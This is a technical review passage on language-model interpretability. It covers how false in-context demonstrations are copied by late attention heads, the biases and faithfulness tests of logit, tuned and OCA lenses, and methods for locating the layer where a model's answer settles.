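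where $K$ is the number of possible labels. In an invented prompt with three labels, suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on labels that follow inputs of the same class, 0.2 on the other labels and 0.3 elsewhere. Its score is $0.5 - 0.2/2 = 0.4$. Dividing by $K-1$ gives a score of zero to a head that attends to all classes equally. With 0.3 on each of the three classes, for example, the score is $0.3 - 0.6/2 = 0$.

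The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are true. A head with a high score would copy correct labels from a correct prompt in the same way, so the word "false" describes the prompt more than the head.

Halawi and colleagues averaged each head's score over false prompts from Unnatural, their toy dataset. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers in all three models. They then zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct labels fell by about 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads made little difference and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers had picked the five heads using Unnatural, so the result can't come from choosing heads to fit the test data.

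The effect was less consistent with other kinds of false label. Removing the five heads reduced the gap by an average of 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for half-correct ones. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, removing them slightly widened the gap under half-correct labels, while removing random heads narrowed it. Each average is also a mean of percentages, so a dataset with a small initial gap can produce a huge percentage and skew the result. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with random labels, the calculated reduction was 116% for removing the five heads and 47% for removing random heads.

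To test the third property, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output alone and measured how much more it raised the permuted label's logit than the correct label's. The five heads averaged 6.5, while 100 random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. So the five heads do push towards the false label. The size of the difference is less informative, because the lens normalises a single head's small output as if it were a whole hidden state, so 6.5 is not the amount a head adds to the final score.

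### Why most of the gap remains

Removing the five heads leaves about 61% of the gap. One possible reason is that other heads do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that in a small trained network, removing any induction head except the strongest had almost no visible effect, although many of them could contribute. Turning off all the heads but one showed much more clearly what each could do. Halawi and colleagues found larger improvements on Unnatural when they removed 15, 35 or 75 heads.

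In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found the same redundancy in newer models. They studied how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B label short sentences from examples. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with those stored classes and copy the matching labels. The reader heads behave much like Halawi and colleagues' five false induction heads, but there are far more of them, and no single one is necessary.

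But redundancy among late heads can't be the whole explanation. In the table above, removing every head after layer 16 of GPT-J cuts the gap by 40%, from 28.1 points to 16.9. Removing five heads achieved about the same reduction, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a ratio of averages and the other an average of ratios. The other 60% of the gap must come from false-label information that has already reached the last token by layer 16.

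Zeroing a head's output is also a crude way to remove the head. If the output is usually far from zero, zeroing it gives later layers hidden states unlike any they received in training. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing each head's output with its average.

The average has to come from suitable prompts, though. Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the others' outputs at the last token with averages from ordinary text. The model then preferred the wrong label, and it did equally badly when they kept random heads or none at all, so this test could not show which heads mattered. When they used averages from matching prompts instead, keeping the identified heads worked clearly better than keeping random ones.

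Large models tolerate small removals. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted or swapped single layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. This changed the output little, except at the first layer, whose removal was catastrophic, and in some models at the last. Belrose and colleagues also found that deleting any one layer except the first hardly affected how well a model predicted text. Zeroing five heads is therefore probably a mild disturbance. Zeroing the heads in twelve consecutive layers is a much larger one, and the best evidence that GPT-J tolerates it is its 64.5% accuracy under correct labels.

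Liu tested two interventions on Pythia-1B, using prompts whose labels were all the same wrong answer. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs under a balanced prompt recovered 88% of the lost probability of the correct answer. But zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to the wrong answer didn't help, and lowered accuracy on the balanced prompts. Replacement gives the model information from correct examples, while zeroing only removes information, which may not help if the remaining heads still carry the wrong label.

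### Have the early layers used the examples yet?

These results suggest that early readings are robust because the false labels reach the last token through late attention heads, so a reading taken before those heads contains little false information. On this view, the early layers have not yet used the examples, rather than used and rejected them.

The GPT-J results partly support this. Blocking the late heads has the same effect as exiting before them, and the heads that copy labels appear around the critical layers. But the model still loses about 16 points to false labels at layer 16, so the examples already have some influence by then.

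The early influence of false examples may be harmless. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which a model identifies the task from examples and applies what it learned in pretraining, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model can still recognize from forty mislabelled film reviews that the task is to call reviews "positive" or "negative". Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified different attention heads for the two functions and supported the division with ablations. If recognition happens first, a middle layer could benefit from false examples before the model learns their false mapping.

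Removing all the late heads can't test this idea well, because it also stops the last token from attending to the review being labeled. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more precise method. From a chosen layer onwards, it blocks attention to the instructions and examples but not to the sentence being translated. Applying this method to false demonstrations would show how much of the drop in accuracy in late layers comes from the examples themselves.

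A stronger version of the explanation, in which early layers don't use the context anywhere, is probably false. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that accept both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork and then asked about it. MLPs in the early and middle layers normally retrieve stored facts at the tokens that name the subject. Blocking attention from those tokens to the false statement shifted the answers strongly towards the stored fact, and restoring the MLPs' outputs from the undisturbed run removed most of that shift. So the early attention heads had been using the context to suppress the MLPs' recall.

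When an image showed the subject instead, the models took longer to identify it, and the suppression largely failed. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. These findings also make it harder to separate the roles of heads and MLPs in the GPT-J results, since a head can change an answer by changing what later MLPs do.

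The context can therefore affect early layers at tokens other than the last one, where the logit lens isn't usually applied. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiments, a user's wrong opinion affected the last token's hidden state before the logit lens showed any preference among the answers. The remaining, narrower explanation is that in GPT-J, information from the prompt about which false label goes with which class mostly reaches the last token after the early readings, though some of it is there by layer 16.

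### When the prompt is right and the model is wrong

If early readings are robust because they contain less of the prompt, they should be worse when the prompt is right and the model's prior belief is wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the men's football world champions. A prompt that reports Spain's victory in the 2026 final should override this belief. A reading that the prompt did not affect would still be "Argentina", so its robustness would make it wrong.

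Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" provide a partial test, because the model has no useful prior belief about them and can get the right answer only from the examples. When Gao and Gao removed twenty reader heads from Qwen3-4B on such prompts, the log-probability lead of the correct label fell by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads left it almost unchanged. Copying labels does harm when the demonstrations are false, but here the right answer depends on it. In Halawi and colleagues' A/B experiment, the early readings likewise never rose above chance when the labels had no prior meaning.

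Gao and Gao also measured how far the examples and the words' meanings pull against each other. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B favoured the answer that followed the examples by 5.40 in log-probability. With the two words swapped, it still favoured that answer, but only by 0.35. If $R$ is the part of the lead due to the examples and $P$ the part due to word meaning, then

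$$R + P = 5.40, \qquad R - P = 0.35,$$

which gives $R \approx 2.87$ and $P \approx 2.52$. One might expect $P$ to come from early layers and $R$ from late ones, but Gao and Gao found that the prior also enters through the late layers. Exiting early therefore doesn't neatly remove the examples and keep the prior.

Model size affects whether a model follows flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports earlier findings that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually follow them, while smaller ones could not. In the Qwen3 family, Gao and Gao found that the lead under swapped labels grew from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 at 8 billion. This is an improvement only if the user intended the swap.

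A closer test of the prediction uses instructions instead of examples. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a word it would otherwise be likely to say, so that the correct output requires following the prompt over the prior. The logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability in any condition up to layer 21 of 28. The word's probability then rose until about layer 25, after which it fell if the model went on to obey and kept rising if it didn't. So when the model obeyed, the last few layers made the correction, and exiting at layer 25 would have meant stopping when the forbidden word was most likely.

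For stored facts, a model that exits early may give neither the answer in the prompt nor the one it memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They compared the probabilities of the two answers at each layer in 31 models from four families. The probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network. If early layers held the memorised answer and later layers replaced it, "Warsaw" should have been clearly ahead in the first half. The statements in these prompts are false, but a true update about football would also contradict what the model has stored. A plausible update might still have a different effect from an absurd claim.

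The final choice was also very sensitive to wording. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of". A layer chosen because it was robust with one phrasing could easily do worse with another.

Removing individual heads also has inconsistent effects. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, zeroed parts of a small Gemma model when the prompt contradicted a stored fact. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when the contradiction was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the contradiction was a coherent paragraph. The effect reversed in this way for two of the four most influential heads.

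Removing more heads could also work less well than removing a few. With coherent false paragraphs, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three and 0.14 without the top ten. These results were quite different from the sum of the effects of separate ablations. To address this, Li and colleagues run the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads on the first run and adding scaled copies of them on the second. This can strengthen the influence of either the prompt or the stored knowledge, but someone has to choose which one to strengthen.

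Late layers can also make the answer worse when the prompt is correct. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes models losing information from their context either because attention heads fail to retain it or because MLPs overwrite it with stored knowledge. If late-layer MLPs overwrite it, an earlier layer's prediction could follow the prompt more closely than the final answer does, which is the opposite of what happened in GPT-J.

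## Tests of whether an early reading reflects the model's own computation

When the prompt contains false demonstrations, a logit lens at layer 16 of GPT-J gives better answers than the full model. But the researcher applies the unembedding at layer 16, which GPT-J never does in normal use, so the better answers might come from how the lens turns a hidden state into words rather than from anything the model had worked out. The most direct check is to look for errors that the lens makes regardless of the input.

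### Bias, drift and repeated input in the logit lens

Over a large sample of text, a model's final layer gives each token some average probability. An unbiased lens would give each token that same average at every layer, even if its individual predictions were poor. Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens departs from this in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The KL divergence between the final layer's averages and the lens's was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token one-sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it. For comparison, the final-layer averages of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits.

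The second fault is drift. The unembedding is fitted to the coordinates of the final layer, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the layers in between can "rotate, amplify and mix" the information. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states (which coordinates vary together, and how much) across the layers of Pythia 12B and found that it was less similar the further apart two layers were. This pattern was visible only after they removed two coordinates with enormous variance, which first appear at layer 4. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, where a change harms the logit lens most. A tuned lens trained on one layer still worked fairly well on its neighbours, but it did worse on layers whose covariance was less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78).

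In some models, the logit lens barely reads a prediction at all. On OPT-125M, as on BLOOM, its top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers, probably because the residual stream starts from that token's embedding, which may still dominate it. On a sample text, the lens gave no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, even with nostalgebraist's modification, which runs the model's last layer before the unembedding.

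Constant bias can't explain the GPT-J result, because the calibrated accuracy that Halawi and colleagues used corrects for it. Drift is harder to rule out, since it can distort different inputs differently. But the logit lens isn't trained on labelled reviews, and a distortion unrelated to the labels should lower accuracy towards chance, so drift is unlikely to have produced the ten-point gain.

### Are the readings beliefs?

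People often describe a series of readings as a belief that the model revises as it goes. Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias of the logit lens counts against this. Someone who expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow than today should already be more confident today. A rational agent's current probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. Let $q_\ell(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ read at layer $\ell$, and $p(v)$ its final probability. If both were the beliefs of one rational agent, then over many texts

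$$\mathbb{E}[q_\ell(v)] = \mathbb{E}[p(v)].$$

An agent that breaks this rule will accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.5%, but "the" comes next 5% of the time. The lens's probabilities set the price of tickets that pay a dollar if the next token is "the". A gambler who buys every ticket, without reading the text, spends an average of half a cent per ticket and gets back an average of five cents.

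The argument shows that logit-lens probabilities should not be taken at face value, but it shows less about the model. A fixed correction for each layer can remove most of the bias, so the bias may come from the lens while the hidden state is perfectly informative. The test is also too easy to pass. A lens that ignored the text and always gave every token its overall frequency would be exactly unbiased, but its probabilities would not reflect any belief about that text.

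False demonstrations complicate the argument further. In GPT-J, they shift the readings from the true label towards the false one, and anyone who has seen the prompt can predict this shift, even if the lens has no average bias. But this predictability would show irrationality only if the hidden state at layer 16 already contained the information needed to predict the shift. If most of the information about the false labels arrives later, the early reading could be a sensible estimate from less evidence, and the shift an ordinary update on misleading evidence.

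Some evidence suggests that layers gradually improve a prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which prediction error grows fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly away from that direction. The effect was small, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than for random vectors. However, lower loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee true answers. Continuing a pattern in the prompt usually helps predict what comes next, so late layers that copy false labels could be doing what training rewarded.

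### Causal basis extraction

The tuned lens removes most of the bias, but it has trained weights, and a trained tool can pick up on clues that the model itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore checked whether the lens and the model depend on the same parts of the hidden state. Their method, causal basis extraction, has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states. Erase that direction by setting each hidden state's component along it to the dataset average, so that it no longer varies with the text.
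2. Measure how much this changes the lens's predictions. Writing $r(h,v)$ for the hidden state $h$ after the erasure, the influence of $v$ is
$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(r(h,v))\big).$$
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Erase each of these directions inside the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

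At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the directions with the largest effects on the lens also had the largest effects on the model. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. We would see such directions if the lens relied on information that the model doesn't use.

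The model was more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the researchers erased each direction at every token at once. The model's later attention heads can pass on changes from other tokens, while the lens reads one token at a time.

### Stimulus-response alignment

Causal basis extraction ranks directions by how much they influence the predictions, regardless of which way the predictions move. If erasing a direction pushes the lens towards "dog" and the model towards "cat" by the same amount, the method counts that as agreement. Belrose and colleagues' second test, stimulus-response alignment, corrects this by measuring whether the two predictions move the same way.

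They take the ten most influential directions at a layer and replace that part of one token's hidden state with the same part from a randomly chosen text. The stimulus $S$ is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's. The alignment is a cosine similarity between them,

$$\mathrm{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\langle S,R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w},$$

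with weights $w$ taken from the model's original output so that rare tokens count for little. Suppose there are only two tokens, with equal weights. If the lens moves by +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat" and the model moves by +2 and −2, the alignment is 1. If the model moves by −2 and +2, it is −1.

In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The rise is unsurprising because near the final layer the model has little left to do except apply the unembedding, which the lens also does, so their results should be close. The test is most informative in the middle layers, where overthinking appears, but agreement is weaker there. Both causal tests used ordinary text, so they don't show how faithful the lens is when the prompt is full of false labels.

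### Letting the model finish without new information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, a reading that uses more of the model's own computation. Above a chosen layer, it replaces the output of each attention layer at the last token with a constant vector and lets the MLPs run as usual. The last token then receives nothing more from the rest of the prompt, but the model can still process the information already there. Li and Janson train the constants to keep the prediction as close as possible to the full model's.

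Replacing a component with its best constant is similar to what Halawi and colleagues did when they zeroed the late attention heads, but the constant is a better replacement than zero. Li and Janson point out that removing a component can do damage in two ways. It deletes information, and the replacement value can also give later layers wrong information, for instance by resembling the value for some other input. The best constant minimizes the second kind of damage. In GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names, replacing a typical component with its best constant did only 11% as much damage as setting it to zero.

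Because the OCA lens uses the same constants for every prompt, anything prompt-specific in the reading must come from the hidden state and the model's own MLPs. The OCA lens also has far fewer numbers to train than the tuned lens. For a reading at layer 16 of GPT2-XL, it needs 32 vectors of 1,600 numbers, or about 51,000 in all, while the tuned lens needs a matrix of about 2.6 million entries.

Even so, the OCA lens matched the model's output better than the tuned lens did. In GPT2-XL, its prediction loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's loss never fell that low, even at the last layer. Li and Janson also repeated versions of the two causal tests, disturbing the hidden state in several ways, and the OCA lens did better on both tests at all layers.

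They then applied both lenses to GPT2-XL with true and false demonstrations, using 2,000 samples from each of 15 of Halawi and colleagues' datasets. They calculated each lens's accuracy boost by subtracting the accuracy of the model's output from the lens's accuracy at its best layer. With false demonstrations, the OCA lens gave the larger boost on 11 of the 15 datasets. The more faithful lens tended to show a larger early advantage, which is evidence that the advantage isn't an artefact of poor lenses.

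The details are less favourable to the idea that early layers escape false labels in particular. Li and Janson report these boosts for DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset:

| Lens | Boost, true demonstrations | Boost, false demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | 2.9 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| OCA lens | 18.0 | 28.8 | 10.8 |

The OCA lens raised accuracy with both true and false demonstrations, but more with true ones, so the part of the boost specific to false labels shrank. With true demonstrations, it beat the tuned lens on 12 of the 15 datasets. Picking the best of 48 layers after seeing the scores also inflates every boost, since some layer will do well by luck.

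An OCA reading also measures something slightly different from a logit-lens reading, namely what the model would predict from the hidden state if no more information from the prompt reached the last token. The late MLPs may compute part of that prediction, so a correct OCA reading at layer 16 doesn't establish that the answer was already complete at that layer.

### Frequent tokens in the earliest layers

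Even the trained lenses become hard to interpret close to the input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of the early predictions of these common tokens changed before the final layer, as did nearly all the early predictions of rare tokens.

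Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more context. But the tuned lens itself could produce the early predictions of common tokens. If a hidden state contains almost no information about the next token, the best way to match the final output on average is to predict common tokens, and the tuned lens can learn to do this through the constant it adds at each layer. The logit lens has no such constant, and on the same early layers it mostly predicted rare tokens.

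Gupta and colleagues tested for this artefact by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" in its training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This rules out the simplest version of the artefact, in which the lens predicts "the" only because it was trained so heavily on it. But they reduced the weight of only one token. A constant that raises the scores of "a" and "of" may also raise the score of "the" if the unembedding represents these words similarly.

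*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct check on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, removing the tuned lens's constant, which is the same for every input, made its readings almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage in those layers came entirely from the constant. If the same holds in Pythia, the frequent-token readings reflect token frequencies in English and the lens itself, so they shouldn't be described as the model's guesses.

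In later layers, Gupta and colleagues found better agreement between the tuned lens and the model. They took the last token's hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the answer switched at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above all other tokens. In Llama3-8B, the lens ranked them first only after the switch, partly because it kept "neutral", which was not an option, near the top.

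On the sentiment task, the tuned lens also favoured "positive" on average at almost every layer of Pythia-6.9B. A raw reading of "positive" from the middle of that model is therefore weak evidence by itself, so calibrated accuracy is worth using with trained lenses too.

### OmniLens and larger models

Most of these tests used small models, partly because training a tuned lens for a large model takes a lot of computing resources. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduced the resources needed with a method called OmniLens. It replaces each layer's full matrix with the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, which limits the correction to 64 independent directions. They also trained on a subset of the vocabulary at a time. This let them train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP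 outputs as well as the residual stream.

They tested how much accuracy the thin lens loses on GPT-2 Small, where a full tuned lens takes little enough compute to use as a reference. The thin lens has a sixth as many weights. The two lenses gave the same top token 88.8% of the time at the final layer but only 56.7% at the first. The full lens also matched the model's output worst in the earliest layers, so the thin matrices are not the only problem. High agreement between the lenses doesn't show that either one reads the model correctly.

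OmniLens also gives a reason not to treat a lens's matrix as a description of the model. When Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the full lens's correction to its 64 most important directions, the final-layer divergence from the model's output rose by 54%. A lens trained with 64 directions from the start came within 7% of the full one. Two different matrices can therefore give nearly the same predictions, so we can't infer from either how the model transforms its hidden state. They describe lenses as observational for this sort of reason. They also found that the components where a behaviour was easiest to see were not always the best places to change it.

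### Forecasting the output instead of reading the layer

The most serious objection is that even an unbiased tuned lens with a perfect fit may predict an answer the model hasn't computed yet. The lens learns to match the final output, so a good fit at layer 16 shows only that the hidden state there contains enough information to predict that output. The model may not compute the answer until a later layer, such as layer 25.

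*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives examples of this skipping ahead. In one, the model identifies the planet Mars before reaching the answer, "red". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens produces meaningless fragments until about 58%, then "Mars" and then "red". The Jacobian lens, which estimates how the hidden state affects outputs, gives "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The tuned lens apparently uses early clues to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then outputs the most likely word of that kind. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those steps than the logit lens did, although it was the best predictor of the final output at every depth.

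The causal tests don't rule out that a lens predicts an answer the model hasn't yet computed. Suppose a direction at layer 10 encodes the clues that identify Mars. The lens uses that direction to predict "red", while the model uses it to find "Mars" and later "red". Erasing the direction changes both outputs in the same way, so the lens passes both tests even though the hidden state didn't contain "red". Li and Janson make the related point that a lens may respond to signs of information that attention heads will bring in later.

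*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the best linear forecast of the output would have the same slope as the average causal effect of changing the state. In real models the two differ systematically, which the paper attributes to non-Gaussian hidden states and nonlinear later layers.

### When the reading is right and the output is wrong

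Skipping ahead can explain overthinking only when the forecast fails, because a perfect forecast would be wrong whenever the output was. For example, a lens trained on ordinary text may forecast "negative" for a gloomy review even when the prompt's labels are swapped and the model goes on to output "positive". The reading is then right and the output wrong, but later layers need not have overwritten a correct answer, since the model may never have formed one.

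The two explanations predict the same reading, so the tuned-lens results on BLOOM and GPT-Neo are consistent with both. Training a tuned lens on prompts with false demonstrations would help distinguish them. If that lens could predict the model's wrong answers from layers where the ordinary lens gives right ones, the early hidden state must already contain much of what causes the errors.

The GPT-J result doesn't depend on a trained lens, which is the best reply to the objection. The logit lens has no weights of its own, so it can't have learned to forecast anything. Zeroing GPT-J's late attention heads, with the late MLPs still running, also gave almost the same accuracy under permuted labels as the logit lens did at layer 16, and in that experiment the answers came from the model's own last layer. The OCA results on GPT2-XL support the same reply with a gentler form of ablation, though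 its constants were trained to match the output.

This makes it likely that GPT-J's hidden state at layer 16 contains information about the correct label in a form that the model's later parts can use. It doesn't show that the intact model had chosen that label. The unembedding could be picking up only an association between gloomy words and "negative". The two accuracies are also averages, so the logit lens and the altered model may be right about different reviews.

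## Locating the layer at which the final answer is settled

Researchers use at least three tests to find the decision layer of a model such as GPT-J, which is the layer after which the answer no longer changes. These tests can give different results for the same question.

### Three tests on one question

Suppose an eight-layer model answers C to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. In these invented readings, a lens ranks the four options at each layer:

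| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top option | D | B | B | B | C | C | C | C |
| Rank of C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Prediction depth is the first layer from which the top answer stays the same through the final layer. Here it is 5, because C becomes the top answer at layer 5 and remains so. B's earlier lead doesn't affect the depth because it doesn't last.

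Another test is to find the layer where the eventual answer's rank improves most. C climbs two places at layer 3 and only one at layer 5, so this test gives layer 3, even though B is still ahead there. If C had stayed in fourth place through layer 4, it would have climbed three places at layer 5, and both tests would have given layer 5.

The remaining test, activation patching, requires running the model again, so we can't apply it to these readings. A researcher runs the model on a similar question that it answers with A, then copies the last token's hidden state at one layer into the same layer of the run on our question. If the model still answers C, the layers above have rebuilt that answer from the rest of the prompt. If it switches to A, the copied state was enough to determine the output. This test defines the decision layer as the earliest one from which such swaps reliably change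 the answer. Patching needs no lens, but it gives the later layers a mixture of states from two prompts, which they would never normally receive.

None of these tests uses the fact that B is correct. Prediction depth and the rank test compare each layer with the model's own final answer, and patching compares it with the answer from another run. If the correct answer were C or D, every result would be the same. A decision layer tells us when the model stopped changing its answer, which it can do just as firmly when it is wrong. (Critical layers, by contrast, come from comparing accuracy under true and false demonstrations.)

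In overthinking, an intermediate layer gives the right answer and the last layer gives a wrong one. The answer must have changed in between, so the prediction depth for that question is later than the layer that gave the right answer. On the questions where GPT-J's middle layers are right and its output is wrong, the right answers therefore come from layers before the answer settled.

### Appearing early and settling early

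*Darkness Visible* (2026) applies a tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text and records the layer at which the correct next token first becomes the top prediction. "Lincoln" leads after "Abraham" from the first layer, while in another sentence "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the second-to-last layer. The paper calls reaching the top "lock-in", but its figures show that the lead is often temporary. The correct token led at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final prediction was right for only 39%, so for about 8% of tokens the correct prediction took the lead and then lost it. Some of these early successes were probably luck, because the tuned lens often predicts common words in the first layers.

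Prediction depth comes from research on image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found that images a network settles on only in its late layers also tend to be learned late in training. Belrose and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia 12B, which has 143 public training checkpoints. For each multiple-choice question, they found the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing and compared it with the prediction depth in the finished model. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight tasks, including two where it was negative (−0.10 and −0.34). Measured prediction depth therefore depends a good deal on the lens. The tuned lens looks better here, though its tendency to skip ahead may place the depth too early.

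Both measures in this comparison track when an answer stops changing, so the correlation doesn't depend on the model being right. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia 12B scored 21.4%, below chance, but the correlation was still 0.50.

In generated text, the depth varies from word to word. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the token the model eventually produced ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened at around layer 5 for words like "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token reached the top at about layer 27 of 32, the second at 20 and the third at 12. "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York". Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they instead recorded the last time a token entered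 the top ranks, which is closer to the point where the prediction settles.

### The hard decision layer

Although the depth varies this much between words, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report a fixed decision layer for multiple-choice questions in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. The prompt ended with an open bracket so that the next token would be an option letter. At each layer, they ranked the four letters with the logit lens, then averaged the rank of the model's eventual answer over all the questions. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most.

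The printed formula for it appears to have its sign reversed:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell}(1) - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell-1}(1)\right].$$

Rank 1 is the best, so an improvement from fourth place to second gives −2, and taking the maximum gives the layer where the rank worsens most. The text describes the largest *decrease* in average rank, and the results fit that description, so the error is probably in the formula, not the experiment. Swapping the two terms corrects the formula.

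The table shows 8 of the 16 results. The last column is the average rank of the model's final answer at the hard decision layer.

| Model (layers) | Dataset | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Rank of eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B (36) | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 4B (36) | SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
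| Llama 8B (32) | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Llama 8B (32) | MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| Llama 8B (32) | SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| Granite 2B (40) | QASC | 32 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| Granite 2B (40) | SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B (32) | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.36 |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about what "before" and "after" mean. One describes them as averages over all the layers on each side, while others repeat some of the same numbers but describe them as accuracies at single layers.

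Qwen had usually settled on its answer by layer 25, where the eventual answer's average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that it ranked first on 99 of them. Llama's ranking changes most at layer 18, but the model often settles later. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer's average rank at that layer was 1.97. Since it can be at most three places below first on any question, some other option must have ranked higher on at least 33 of the 100 questions. Accuracy rose by another 14 points after layer 18.

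The layer is the same across datasets in Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moves from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite, although the paper calls it fixed across datasets. The paper also describes accuracy before that layer as at the chance level of 25%, but Mistral scored 45% on CommonsenseQA.

Accuracy rose after the hard decision layer in 14 of the 16 results. The only sizeable fall was Llama's on SuperGPQA, from 0.41 to 0.32. This could be overthinking on an ordinary prompt, but it could also be chance, since each accuracy is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of nearly 0.05. None of the prompts contained false demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether these would make the answer settle at a later layer.

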